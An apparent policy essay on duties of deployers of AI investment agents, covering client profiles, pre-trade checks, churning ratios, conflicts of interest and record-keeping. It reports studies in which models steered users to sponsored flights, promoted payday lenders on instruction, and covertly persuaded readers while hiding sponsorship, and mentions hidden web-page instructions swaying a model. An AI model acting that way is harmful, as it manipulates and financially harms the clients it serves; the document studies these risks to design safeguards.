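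The procedure limits collection because the deployer must tie every fact to an action that needs it. Our client has to say that she needs $15,000 within 18 months, but not what the money is for. The agent needs her card's balance and interest rate, but not a list of her purchases. If she connects her bank account, the agent can save those figures and discard the transactions, and it has no reason to read her messages. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, counts both inappropriate requests for sensitive information and promises of guaranteed returns as compliance violations.

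Collecting less can also make advice fairer. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share of diversified stock funds to men than to women. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote, and the rest appeared when the researchers added "man" or "woman" to otherwise identical messages. An agent that doesn't need a client's gender shouldn't pass it to the model, and asking everyone the same core questions might reduce the difference that comes from what clients write.

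The deployer should also use the client's profile only to serve her, and not to target advertising, set her fees or sell leads. Lenders would pay well for a list of people who owe money at 22% interest. Access logs would let an auditor see who opened a profile and for what purpose.

These measures don't fully answer the objection. Even a minimal profile reveals that she has $30,000 and an expensive debt, which would interest a fraudster. The deployer can't delete the profile straight after a trade, because an auditor needs it to judge whether the trade was suitable. An agent that manages her money also has to keep learning about her. For broader advice, ESMA wants firms to encourage clients to disclose investments they hold elsewhere.

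A client may reasonably decide that this is too much to disclose. Without a profile, she can still get explanations and rankings by cost, but not a personal recommendation. The stop rule also prevents a deployer from using privacy as an excuse for not knowing a client's circumstances, since an agent that hasn't asked about them can't make a personal recommendation.

### The obligation

| Part | Collecting the client's circumstances |
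|---|---|
| Who | The deployer |
| What | Obtain every fact on its written list for the planned action, resolve contradictions with the client, and have her confirm a summary |
| When | Before the agent first recommends or makes a discretionary trade, and again when a fact reaches its review date or the deployer learns of a relevant life event |
| Record | The list in force at the time, each question and answer with its date and source, the resolution of each contradiction, the confirmed summary and any later changes |
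| Failure | A recommendation or discretionary trade while a needed fact was missing, expired, contradictory or unconfirmed, or the collection of a fact that no planned action needs |

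## Checking an action before the agent takes it

An agent can have a complete client profile and still place an order that conflicts with it. The deployer therefore needs a checkpoint between the model that proposes an order and the system that sends it to the market. Software at the checkpoint compares the order with the client's instructions and profile and with the agent's earlier trades.

The client who asked to trade with $20,000 can afford to risk only $7,000, because she has a large payment due and credit card debt. Suppose she accepts that limit and moves $7,000 into an account for the agent.

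### Five checks in order

1. Does the mandate allow the action? The software compares the product, amount and date with the authority she has given the agent.
2. Does the deployer understand the product? The agent may buy only from a list of products whose risks, fees and exit terms the deployer has reviewed.
3. Does the action fit the client profile? The software counts everything she already has at risk, as well as the new order.
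4. Is a plainly better alternative available? An alternative is plainly better if it does the same job for less and has no drawback that matters to this client.
5. Does the whole series of actions still make sense? The software adds the order to the agent's earlier trades and calculates what they cost her together.

The simplest checks come first. If the consumer has forbidden a purchase, there is no need to compare its fees. The search for alternatives has to follow the profile check, because which fund is better depends on what she needs.

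Suppose the agent proposes to buy $1,750 of the index fund that charges 0.75% a year. Her mandate allows fund purchases of up to $2,000 each, and the fund is on the deployer's list. She already holds $5,000 in shares, so the order would bring her total to $6,750, within her limit. The order fails the fourth check because another fund tracks the same index for 0.05% a year. The agent can switch to that fund, but the software should then start again from the first check, since her mandate might not cover the cheaper fund.

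The profile check also has to account for losses. If the agent loses $2,000, her savings fall to $28,000, and she can afford to lose only $5,000 more. A $7,000 cap on the account balance would let her replace the lost $2,000 and risk money she needs, so the cap should apply to the total she pays in.

| Check | Fixed rule outside the model | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Product type, amount, expiry date, need for approval | What she meant by an unclear instruction |
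| Product | Whether the product is on the list and its data is current | Whether an unusual term changes the risk, which staff should decide before listing it |
| Profile | Total at risk, date she needs the money, missing facts | Whether the product fits her goals and attitude to risk |
| Alternative | Cost, for products that are otherwise the same | Whether a real difference justifies a higher cost |
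| Series | Turnover, total costs, quick resales | Whether the trades follow a plan that serves her |

The model can make most of the judgements in the right-hand column, but only to make the result stricter, so it may stop an order that the fixed rules allow but may not release one that they forbid. A persistent client or a web page with hidden instructions can lead the model to make an exception, but a limit built into the account applies regardless of what the model has read.

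Some companies already set limits this way. The Finance Magnates article *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* describes an agent from the broker ThinkMarkets that can place trades but not touch client funds. The crypto exchange Bybit keeps AI trading in an account walled off from the client's main balance. These arrangements limit how much money an agent can reach, but they don't prevent it from trading too often with the money it has.

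### When harmless trades add up

Over a year, the agent makes 48 purchases of $1,750 each, selling earlier holdings to pay for them. Trading costs are $7 per purchase, including the sale that funds it, and the deployer charges $30 a month for the model. Each order is within the mandate, buys an approved fund, and on its own has a trading cost of 0.4%.

US regulators use two measures to judge such a series. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) defines the turnover rate as total purchases divided by the average monthly investment. That average is the net investment at the end of each month, excluding loans, added up and divided by the number of months. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return that the client's average equity must earn to pay commissions and other expenses. Equity is what the account is worth after subtracting anything she has borrowed. If both averages are $7,000, the results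 for the year are:

Turnover = $84,000 / $7,000 = 12

Cost-to-equity = ($336 + $360) / $7,000 = 9.9%

The agent has in effect replaced the whole account once a month. Her investments must earn $696 before she makes any profit. If they grew by 6%, they would earn $420, and she would end the year $276 worse off.

According to FINRA, a turnover rate of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading. Her turnover rate is 12, but her cost-to-equity ratio is only about 10%, mainly because her trades are cheap. A turnover rate of 6 produces a cost-to-equity ratio of 20% only if trading costs about 3.3 cents per dollar of purchases, and her trades cost 0.4 cents. At that price, and with the same model fee, the agent could turn over her account about 37 times a year before the ratio passed 20%.

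Older cases involved much higher costs. ThinkAdvisor's *Rep Churned Senior Business Owner's Account, Violated Reg BI* (2024) reports that trading by a broker named Krapf produced a turnover of 23 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 104%, so each dollar of purchases cost about 4.5 cents. In a case against another broker, Flower, FINRA (2021) put the cost-to-equity ratios at 69% to 176%, which made a profit virtually impossible. FINRA also describes a client called Laura, who lost more than $9,000 in under a year while her broker earned more than $11,000 in commissions, enough to account for her loss.

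Because trading is cheap, turnover is a more sensitive warning sign than cost for an agent, but a deployer still needs the cost measure because turnover doesn't include fixed fees. A client with $1,000 to trade would pay $360 a year for the model, or 36% of her money, even if the agent never placed an order. The series check should stop that service before the first trade.

Whether a turnover or cost-to-equity ratio is too high depends on the client's profile, and neither marker is a legal limit. FINRA cites a case in which a turnover of 3.21 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% were too high for clients with conservative objectives. In a 1989 case, a disciplinary panel accepted a turnover of 9.6 for clients with highly speculative objectives and enough money to withstand the losses.

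Our client's turnover of 12 exceeds even that figure, and she has a debt and a large bill to pay, so the agent should stop trading. The model fee strengthens the case for stopping, since without it her cost-to-equity ratio is only 4.8%. The definition refers to "other expenses" without mentioning AI models, but a deployer should include the fee because the client pays it to have the agent trade and it reduces her return just as a commission would.

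Counting trades is a poor substitute for either ratio. Krapf recommended 58 transactions between October 2019 and April 2022, only about two a month, but they cost the client $96,496. The software must account for the size of each trade. It should also flag quick resales, because FINRA treats in-and-out trading, in which a broker sells holdings, buys others and soon sells those too, as a "hallmark" of excessive trading that can be enough by itself to establish it. ThinkAdvisor reports that Krapf recommended buying nearly $82,000 of shares in a semiconductor company and selling them at a loss the same day, which generated $2,000 in commissions.

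New accounts can produce false alarms. A client who invests $7,000 in January and then leaves it alone has a turnover of 1 after a month, which becomes 12 if the software annualises it. The software should leave the initial investment out of any annualised figure. A deployer could then have staff review an account when its turnover reaches 3, since FINRA notes that rates between 3 and 6 may lead to liability. At 6, the software could suspend the agent's discretionary trading until someone approves a reason to continue.

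### Proceed, ask, warn or refuse

An order that passes all five checks can proceed. If it fails one, the right response depends on whether the client can fix the problem and who proposed the order.

The agent should ask the customer a question when her answer could change the result. She can supply a missing date or widen the mandate, but her answer can't make up for the deployer's failure to review a product. The agent should warn her when an order she has chosen herself looks like a mistake. It must not use a warning to get her to accept its own unsuitable proposal, because the suitability and best-interest rules forbid the recommendation even if she accepts the risk.

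| Failed check | The agent's own proposal | The client's own order |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Ask whether she wants to widen it | Ask her to place the order directly |
| Product | Refuse | Warn that the deployer hasn't reviewed it, or refuse to offer it |
| Profile | Ask if a fact is missing, otherwise refuse | Warn, with the effect on her plans in dollars |
| Alternative | Replace the order and start again | Warn that a cheaper equivalent exists |
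| Series | Refuse, and suspend discretionary trading | Warn, with the total cost for the year |

The table covers the agent's conduct after the deployer has met its legal duties, such as the appropriateness test. A warning that names a better fund is also a recommendation, so that fund must pass the same checks.

Too many questions would make the agent useless, and too many refusals would push clients to act without it. A deployer can reduce questions and refusals by having the model look for an order that passes the check before it contacts the client. In the index fund example, the client never needs to hear about the 0.75% fund.

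### From approving each trade to setting limits

The client can approve every transaction or let the agent trade freely within preset limits. She can also choose a middle option, either approving a plan and leaving only the timing to the agent, or letting the agent handle routine orders and bring her only the exceptions, such as large orders or new products.

Reversibility is a good guide to which arrangement fits. The FCA's *The Mills Review* expects firms to automate routine, lower-risk and reversible work first and to keep human approval for riskier steps. Moving cash between two instant-access savings accounts is easy to undo, but selling the same amount of a fund with an exit charge isn't.

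A mandate should be specific enough for software to enforce, which an instruction to "trade sensibly" is not. Our client's mandate could let the agent trade funds on the deployer's list until December 31, without borrowing, and limit each order to $2,000 and total deposits to $7,000. It could also require her approval for any order above $1,000 and stop all trading if the account falls below $6,000.

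Those limits would still permit most of the 48 purchases, subject to her approval, because none of them restricts how often the agent trades. The mandate also needs a yearly limit on the number of purchases or on trading costs. With a $100 limit on trading costs, the agent would have to stop after 14 purchases that each cost $7 to make.

A budget also leaves some doubt about what the client has agreed to. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month. She hasn't specifically authorised any one payment, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised. The firm suggests regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with whether the user authorised the agent to act and within what parameters.

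*The Mills Review* proposes a similar test. A client should be able to give "bounded, revocable consent", and a firm should be able to show that each action falls within a live, properly scoped delegation. Open banking consent in the UK is time-limited, scoped and revocable, but it still requires a person to click "approve". The UK has no standard way for a client to delegate a wider range of financial actions to an agent. Until it does, the FCA review expects firms to demand their own confirmation at every step if they can't settle who is liable for another company's agent.

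#### The FCA's good and poor practice

The FCA has begun to describe what firms should do in the meantime. On October 19, 2026, it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test their systems. It updated the page on December 1. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The guidance applies existing rules, in line with the FCA's long-standing position that it won't introduce rules specific to AI.

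Besides the clear limits O'Hanlon reports, Albu says the FCA wants firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. When a client's own agent contacts a firm, the firm should work out what the client has consented to and what the agent may do.

These expectations leave the design to the firm. A deployer could test whether a limit is clear by giving two staff members the same mandate and 50 sample orders. If they disagree about which orders the mandate allows, the client probably doesn't know what she has authorised either. The deployer could also simulate a lost price feed or a 10% market fall in an hour to see whether the limits still hold.

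### Whether warnings and approvals protect the client

Having the user approve each trade sounds like the safest arrangement. In the UK survey for *The Mills Review*, 30% said they would use AI that asks permission before each action, compared with 20% for AI that acts on preset instructions or goals and 36% for AI that only makes recommendations. These answers don't show how carefully people would read each request before approving it.

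A client who already trusts the agent may read its request for approval as reassurance that the order is sound. The same survey classed 19% of adults as confident in using AI but less aware of its limitations, and another 7% as less aware and not confident. The FCA review describes the 7% as vulnerable to over-reliance. It also warns that people who hand their thinking to AI may become less likely to question its recommendations.

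FINRA's rule on excessive trading once applied only to brokers who controlled the client's account, according to the older text quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Suitability Rule and the Unsophisticated Investor*. A broker could have control even if the client agreed to every trade, as long as she routinely followed his advice because she couldn't evaluate it. In 2018, FINRA proposed dropping the control requirement, partly because it forced clients to admit that they lacked the skill to judge the advice. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. A client who taps "approve" 48 times may not have evaluated each trade, so the deployer still has a duty to check the series.

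A deployer still needs to test whether its own clients' attention fades and whether they heed warnings, which takes two fairly simple experiments. In the first, it could show volunteers 50 simulated orders, one of which breaks a limit they have set, and vary where that order appears. If 80% reject it when it comes fifth but only 40% when it comes forty-fifth, the approval prompts become less effective with repetition. In the second, it could randomly assign volunteers either a general warning that investments can fall or a personal one with dollar amounts, then compare how many change an unsuitable order. Clients behave differently when their own money is at stake, so the deployer should also track how often they reject real orders and how quickly they approve them.

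Each approval prompt should show the client what she can't see from a single order. After 30 purchases, for example, it could show that trading and model fees have cost her $435 so far this year. The deployer should ask for her approval only on decisions that need her input, such as buying a new type of product. The agent's fixed limits have to protect her even when she doesn't read the prompt.

### A client who insists

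Our client has read why $20,000 is too much. None of her answers has changed, and she tells the agent to use the $20,000 anyway.

She has a serious argument. The money is hers, and a profile never contains everything that matters to her. She may expect help from her family that she doesn't want to discuss with software, or she may value the chance of a large gain more than the deployer thinks she should. If the agent refuses, she can use another application that doesn't check her debts or warn her.

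But she told the agent that she would live on her partner's salary if her pay stopped, so a loss would affect her partner too. If the investment fell by half, she would have $20,000 left to meet $23,000 of commitments. She may also be acting on impulse, or on enthusiasm that the agent encouraged in an earlier conversation.

The legal standards treat her differently. Under the EU appropriateness test, an experienced share buyer would get no warning about the debt or the payment. Even if she failed the test, the firm could still accept her order.

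Under a best-interest duty, the deployer has to consider the debt and the payment, so it can't recommend the $20,000 investment. But a US broker doesn't have to block an order it didn't recommend. Similarly, FINRA cites a 1945 decision in which the SEC held that a broker isn't guilty of overtrading when the client initiates the trades. An adviser has a broader duty and would generally have to advise her against the order.

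If she insists on buying $20,000 of a particular company's shares, she is giving an order, provided the agent didn't suggest the company. If she insists that the agent trade with the $20,000, she is asking it to choose the investments, and regulators have treated a broker's discretionary trades as implicit recommendations. She can accept a risk that doesn't suit her, but her consent doesn't give the deployer a reasonable basis for recommending it. The agent should therefore keep its own trading within $7,000, even if she keeps asking it to trade more.

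For the named shares, the deployer can respect her choice and still protect her from a hasty one:

1. The agent asks once more whether any fact has changed, without suggesting an answer that would raise the limit.
2. It warns her in terms of her own plans: if the shares fall by half, she will be $3,000 short of her payment and card balance.
3. It offers a narrower action, such as investing $7,000 and paying off the card.
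4. If she still wants the shares, she enters the product and amount herself on a screen that the agent can't fill in.

The deployer should then carry out the order if its licence and duties allow. It shouldn't keep repeating the warning until she gives up. It may reasonably refuse an order that could leave her owing money, such as one made with borrowed money. If she wants to raise the agent's limits, a one-day delay would give her time to reconsider, but a reduction should take effect at once. The delay shouldn't apply to an order she places herself, because it could make her miss a good price.

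A deployer could get around this procedure by letting its agent praise a share until the client asks for it, then recording the purchase as her own idea. EU law already denies the execution-only exemption to orders that follow such personalised messages. An auditor should check who first mentioned the product in the conversation leading up to each insisted order. If it was usually the agent, those orders needed a full suitability or best-interest assessment.

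### The obligation

| Part | Checking an action |
|---|---|
| Who | The deployer |
| What | Run the five checks on the final order, enforce the fixed limits in software that the model can't change, and proceed, ask, warn or refuse according to the result |
| When | Before each order goes out, and again if the order, the mandate or the client profile changes |
| Record | The mandate in force, the result of each check, the strongest alternative, turnover and cost-to-equity with the new order included, and any question, warning or approval with the client's reply |
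| Failure | An order that went out without all five checks, an order by the agent that broke a fixed limit, a warning used to push through the agent's own unsuitable proposal, or an order recorded as the client's own when the agent had suggested the product |

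## Finding and controlling conflicts of interest

An order can fit the client's mandate and profile and still serve the deployer at her expense. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a client who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the second seller. The client gets what she asked for within her budget, so she may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

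The check for a plainly better alternative should catch this purchase, but only if the software includes the $425 offer in its comparison. The deployer has the deal and also chooses which options the software compares, so it needs separate controls on the money it receives.

### Where conflicts enter

| Source | How it can change what the agent does | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | A fund provider pays the deployer when a client buys its fund | Contracts and bank records |
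| Paid ranking | A seller pays to appear first, or for a warmer description | Ranking software and the agent's standing instructions |
| Affiliated products | The deployer or developer owns one of the products | Ownership records and the product list |
| Fees that rise with use | The deployer earns more when clients trade more | Billing records and trading volumes |
| Training for engagement | The developer rewards replies that keep clients talking | Training objectives, if the developer shares them |
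| Sellers' content | A seller writes web pages to influence agents | Saved copies of the pages the agent read |

Fees that rise with use are easier to overlook than commissions and ownership, which leave records, because the client may see no charge. Many US brokers charge no commission on share trades and instead take payments from the trading firms that carry out their clients' orders, a practice called payment for order flow. A broker paid this way earns more when a client's agent trades more, whichever shares it buys.

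Designing an agent to keep users engaged can distort its advice even if it doesn't favour any product. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* argues that companies design conversational agents to prolong conversations, and that a fiduciary would put the client's interests above that goal. An investment agent trained to prolong conversations might learn to suggest another trade when the best advice is to do nothing.

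Sellers' content is different because the deployer may gain nothing from it. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) sorts the text that sellers write for AI models into three tiers: real credentials, vague phrases such as "clinically proven", and invented studies or endorsements. Its experiments used invented claims for fictional brands to find the upper limit of such manipulation. A deployer can reduce the risk of manipulation by taking a fund's fees and risks from its official documents and ignoring the provider's marketing pages.

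A sponsor can also influence which questions the agent asks before it ranks anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of influence using synthetic shopping conversations. An agent that favours a share fund could ask our house buyer about her hopes for growth and never ask when she needs her $30,000. Requiring the agent to collect the facts on the written list before it recommends anything makes this harder.

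### Whether models favour a sponsor

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Wu and colleagues, this time testing ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship deals with three airlines. A traveller to Mumbai could choose between two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700.

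The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. In a second experiment, the traveller asked for the cheaper flight by name. The open-weight models still mentioned the sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

In a third experiment, closer to finance, the researchers told each model to promote three payday lenders, then had a person in financial distress ask for help. The open-weight models were counted as promoting payday loans in 95.8% of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models in all 200. The count included any reply that named a lender, even to warn against it, and the researchers checked only 30 replies to estimate how much this affected the results. Since the instruction was explicit, the result mainly shows that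 these models obey a deployer who wants to harm the client. A deployer can't assume that a model's safety training will make up for a bad commercial instruction.

Auditors can miss concealed sponsorship if they use a model to score replies and let it read the tested model's private reasoning. The researchers did this at first, and the scorer counted the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as disclosure to the traveller. As a result, they measured a concealment rate of 3%, when Wu and colleagues had found about 96%.

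When the traveller first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for OpenAI's. A deployer could show such a table by default, so the client doesn't have to know to ask for it. But the table won't show an offer that the agent has left out. Most of the models tested were also small, and the best current models may behave differently.

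### Whether clients notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a conversation with one of five leading models from late 2025. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

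| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Conversation, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Conversation, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Conversation, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

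Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the main persuasion group, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

The label's effect of 5.7 percentage points was too small to rule out chance, and more than half of the people who had seen a warning still chose a sponsored book. Putting sponsored books first with neutral descriptions did not significantly raise the rate at which people chose them above that of the search page. The model's own language did change people's choices. A deployer that keeps payments out of its ranking but lets them affect the explanation would therefore leave the stronger influence on people's choices uncontrolled.

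Clients' satisfaction doesn't reveal a conflict of interest either. People who talked with the model rated the experience more highly than people who used search. When offered $1 in place of their book, people the model had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

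Choosing a free book is a small decision, and the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. Someone investing $30,000 might examine the advice more carefully, but a fund is harder to judge than a book, and a 0.6% fee is easy to miss.

### Disclose, mitigate or eliminate

A deployer with a deal like the one in the $450 example can disclose it to the client before the agent buys. Alternatively, it can mitigate the conflict, for example by taking the same payment from every seller so that her choice doesn't affect what it earns, or eliminate the conflict by ending the deal. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* adds that an agent may refuse to answer if a conflict is harmful enough. If payday lenders fund a platform, the agent should at least say so when a client asks about small-business loans.

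Regulation Best Interest uses all three remedies but relies mostly on disclosure, while MiFID II treats disclosure as a last resort. A firm must first try to prevent or manage a conflict, and it discloses what remains if those measures can't reliably protect the client. Payments from third parties, which EU law calls inducements, have their own rules in Article 24. A portfolio manager, or an adviser who claims to be independent, must pass any commission from a fund provider on to the client. Other investment firms may keep a commission only if it improves the service to the client and doesn't interfere with their duty to act in her best interest. They must tell her the amount, or how they calculate it, before they provide the service.

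Suppose the provider of the 0.6% money-market fund pays the deployer half of that fee, which is $90 a year on $30,000. If an EU agent buys the fund at its own discretion, the deployer is managing a portfolio and must give the client the $90. If the agent only recommends the fund, and the deployer doesn't call its advice independent, the deployer might be able to keep the money by offering the client something extra, such as a yearly suitability review. A US broker could keep it after disclosure, as long as the fund was in the client's best interest and the broker didn't put the $90 ahead of that interest.

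The EU also bans payment for order flow on retail clients' orders, whereas US brokers may accept such payment if they disclose it. The EU approach suits agents better, because a label helped so little in the book experiment. But the EU's inducement rules cover payments to the investment firm, so they might not apply if a fund provider paid the model's developer and the deployer received nothing.

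### The SEC's 2023 proposal

In July 2023, the SEC tried to go further, voting three to two to propose a rule on "predictive data analytics" for brokers and investment advisers. The rule would have applied whenever a firm dealt with investors using an algorithm, model or similar method that predicts, guides or directs investment-related behaviour. This included recommendations as well as app prompts and design features that encourage people to trade.

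A firm would have had to examine each such technology for conflicts and decide whether any conflict placed the firm's interest ahead of investors'. It would then have had to eliminate any that did or neutralise their effect, and disclosure would not have been enough. If a ranking took commissions into account, for example, the firm could have removed them from the calculation or added a counterweight so that they no longer affected the order. The rule would also have closed a gap in Regulation Best Interest, whose duty to mitigate conflicts covers people's incentives but not conflicts built into software.

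The main objection was that the proposal was too broad. Even a simple financial model in a spreadsheet could count as covered technology, and a conflict existed whenever the technology took the firm's interest into account, even if this did no harm. Industry groups argued that firms would drop useful tools because they could not afford to examine them all. They also said the proposal duplicated existing duties and abandoned the long American reliance on disclosure. A firm using a complex model might also be unable to tell which interests had affected an output.

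The SEC considered a revised version in 2024 but never issued one. Its leadership changed in 2025, and that June it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others.

The critics had a good case against the definition, but it is much weaker against a rule for consumer agents that covers only payments and ownership, and applies only when the agent asks questions, chooses products or describes them. The idea of neutralising a conflict is worth keeping because it lets a deployer accept money without letting the money affect the advice.

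New York's Department of Financial Services has since requested information on consumer-facing AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The request covers uses, benefits and risks; data use and training; agents' actions and controls; and cybersecurity. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the department wants to know who pays when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or bank account. These products mostly fall outside the SEC's rules. The request imposes no new duties on deployers, but the answers will inform future policy.

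### A duty of loyalty

In an August 2026 brief for Stanford University's Institute on Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith and colleagues proposed a duty of loyalty to address conflicts that clients can't see. They point to Alexa for Shopping, an Amazon agent that uses a shopper's history to recommend and buy products. Shoppers don't learn how it weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising deals affect its choices. An agent may even accept a website's terms on a client's behalf, so the client never reads the disclosure.

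Lawsuits by clients would not solve the problem, because the harm is hidden and each loss is usually small. Few clients would sue over $25, but a deployer that overcharged a million clients by that amount would have taken $25 million.

Besides requiring disclosure, the proposed duty would forbid a company to steer clients towards its own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" their interests. The company could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the client's instructions, unless the client gave informed consent to other uses. The duty would apply only when the agent acts with authority delegated by the client. Genasci Smith and colleagues think Congress or regulators would have to create this duty, because courts are unlikely to extend ordinary agency law to developers and deployers.

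The word "materially" would be hard to apply in an audit. A company could argue that $25 on a $425 purchase is immaterial, and a court might agree. A deployer therefore needs a numeric threshold for what counts as material.

### The case for subsidised agents

Commissions and advertising can pay for agents that many people could not otherwise afford. For example, a model fee of $30 a month is far too much for a client with $1,000. She would be far better off with a free but conflicted agent, even if it put her money in a fund that charged 0.6% a year when a similar one charged 0.1%, because she would lose only an extra $5 a year. The UK banned commissions on investment advice at the end of 2012, and few people there now use traditional advice, though the ban is just one possible cause.

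Advertising in chatbots can bring in substantial revenue. Maier and colleagues note that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised ad revenue within six weeks.

This is a good argument for letting companies subsidise agents, but not for letting the subsidy depend on what the client buys. A deployer could charge every fund provider on its list the same flat fee, or sell clearly separate advertising for unrelated products. It would probably earn less, since sponsors pay more for influence. The subsidy should also be visible, because clients with more invested might prefer to pay for the agent directly. The same difference in fund charges costs a client with $30,000 thirty times as much as a client with $1,000.

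### A register, a barrier and a price limit

Three controls turn the duty into something an auditor can inspect.

1. **A register of payments.** The deployer lists every payment or benefit connected with a product its agent can choose, with the payer, recipient, amount, dates and trigger. EU investment firms already have to keep an internal list of the inducements they receive. The register for an agent should also cover affiliates and, as far as the deployer can find out, the model's developer. An auditor can compare it with contracts and bank records.
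2. **A barrier between payments and advice.** Payment data must not reach the software that ranks products, or the model that questions the client and describes the options. The barrier has to cover substitutes as well, such as a "partner quality score" set by the sales team. A separate program can add the required disclosure once the agent has fixed its choice.
3. **A limit on unexplained price differences.** If the agent picks a product that costs more than an equivalent one, and the gap exceeds the limit, it must record a reason that concerns the client.

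Suppose the limit is $5 per purchase. The $450 purchase exceeds it by $20, so it would be acceptable only if the agent can point to something the client asked for, such as faster delivery. "Trusted partner" would not count as a reason. For funds, the deployer should compare fees over the time the client plans to hold them. Over eight months, $30,000 costs $20 in the 0.1% fund and $120 in the 0.6% fund, so the agent would have to explain the $100 difference.

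Small gaps can add up, so there should also be a limit on the yearly total. If that limit were $50, an agent that overpaid by $4 each time would exceed it on the 13th purchase. The deployer should also search for alternatives beyond its partners' products, or the comparison may leave out the $425 offer.

| Part | Controlling conflicts of interest |
|---|---|
| Who | The deployer, with information from the developer |
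| What | Keep the register, keep payment data away from questions, rankings and descriptions, and explain price gaps above the limit |
| When | Before a product joins the agent's list, whenever a payment changes, and at each recommendation or purchase |
| Record | The register, the data each step received, the options compared, and the reason for any gap |
| Failure | A payment missing from the register, payment data in a forbidden step, or a gap above the limit without a reason that concerns the client |

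### Preferences learned in training

A conflict can remain despite all three controls if the model learned it in training. *AI Agents and the Law* describes an agent that buys the more expensive of two identical phonographs because the seller has promised to work against animal cruelty, which fits the values the model learned. Nobody paid for this choice, so the register has no entry for it and the barrier has nothing to block. The price limit would catch the conflict in this case because the products are identical.

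Funds are rarely identical, so a biased recommendation can have a plausible justification. A deployer might take commissions from one fund family for years, train its model on records of its past recommendations, and then end the deals. The register correctly shows no current payments, and no payment data reaches the model, but the model has learned to associate that family's names with safe savings. For the house deposit, it picks the family's 0.6% fund over a 0.1% fund with slightly different holdings, citing the longer track record. The track record is real and could matter to a client, so an auditor who reads only this file will probably pass it.

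The conflict of interest created by training an agent for engagement is even harder to detect, because no third party pays and every trade the agent suggests may use the cheapest product available. The harm comes from the number of trades, so only the check on the whole series can detect it.

Recommendation patterns across many clients can reveal a learned preference, but not its source. Crosman (2026) reports in *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended the financial technology company Mercury far more often than licensed institutions in conversations about small-business banking. Such a pattern could result from payments, the training data, content written for AI models, or a product that suits small businesses well. Paired tests that change only the provider's name can help separate these explanations.

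A deployer that trains its own model can leave recommendations it made while it was taking commissions out of the training data. One that licenses a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it should give the model less to decide. The model can help work out which products suit the client, and ordinary software can then choose the cheapest of them unless the client has asked for something else.

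## Keeping records and testing the agent

To find a preference a model learned in training, an auditor needs a record of what the agent did in each case and tests of what it does when only one fact changes.

### What the record must contain

Suppose an agent buys the 0.6% money-market fund for the house buyer in March, and she complains in November. Her profile has changed by then, the fund's fees may have changed, and the developer has probably updated the model. The auditor has to judge the decision on what was true in March, so the deployer must have saved seven things:

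1. **The client profile on that day**, including the date she needed the money.
2. **The options the agent compared**, with their fees at the time.
3. **The payments in play**, such as the $90 a year that the fund's provider paid the deployer.
4. **The reason the agent gave** for its choice.
5. **The approval**, meaning either her confirmation and the screen she saw, or the part of her mandate that made confirmation unnecessary.
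6. **The action**, with its amount, price and time.
7. **The version of the model**, and of the deployer's instructions, tools and settings.

The deployer should save each item as the agent works. If the deployer asks the model in November why the agent bought the fund in March, the model will produce a plausible new explanation, which is not evidence of what happened.

### US and EU record rules

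The SEC's record rules require a broker to keep the information it collects from and gives to a consumer under Regulation Best Interest. The broker must also record which employee, "if any", is responsible for the account. It must keep these records for at least six years after the account closes or the information changes. The EU's main contribution is the suitability statement. Under ESMA's guidelines, a firm should also be able to trace why it gave advice, even if the client did not follow it.

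| What the auditor needs | US broker | EU adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Profile at the time | Required | Required |
| Options considered | Not required | The firm must assess equivalent products, but the statement need not list them |
| Payments in play | The conflicts disclosed to the client | An internal list of payments from third parties |
| Reason given | No general requirement | The suitability statement |
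| Approval | The order record, which must show whether the broker used its own discretion | Recorded communications about the client's order |
| Action | Required | Required |
| Model version | Not mentioned | ESMA expects a record of changes to the algorithm |

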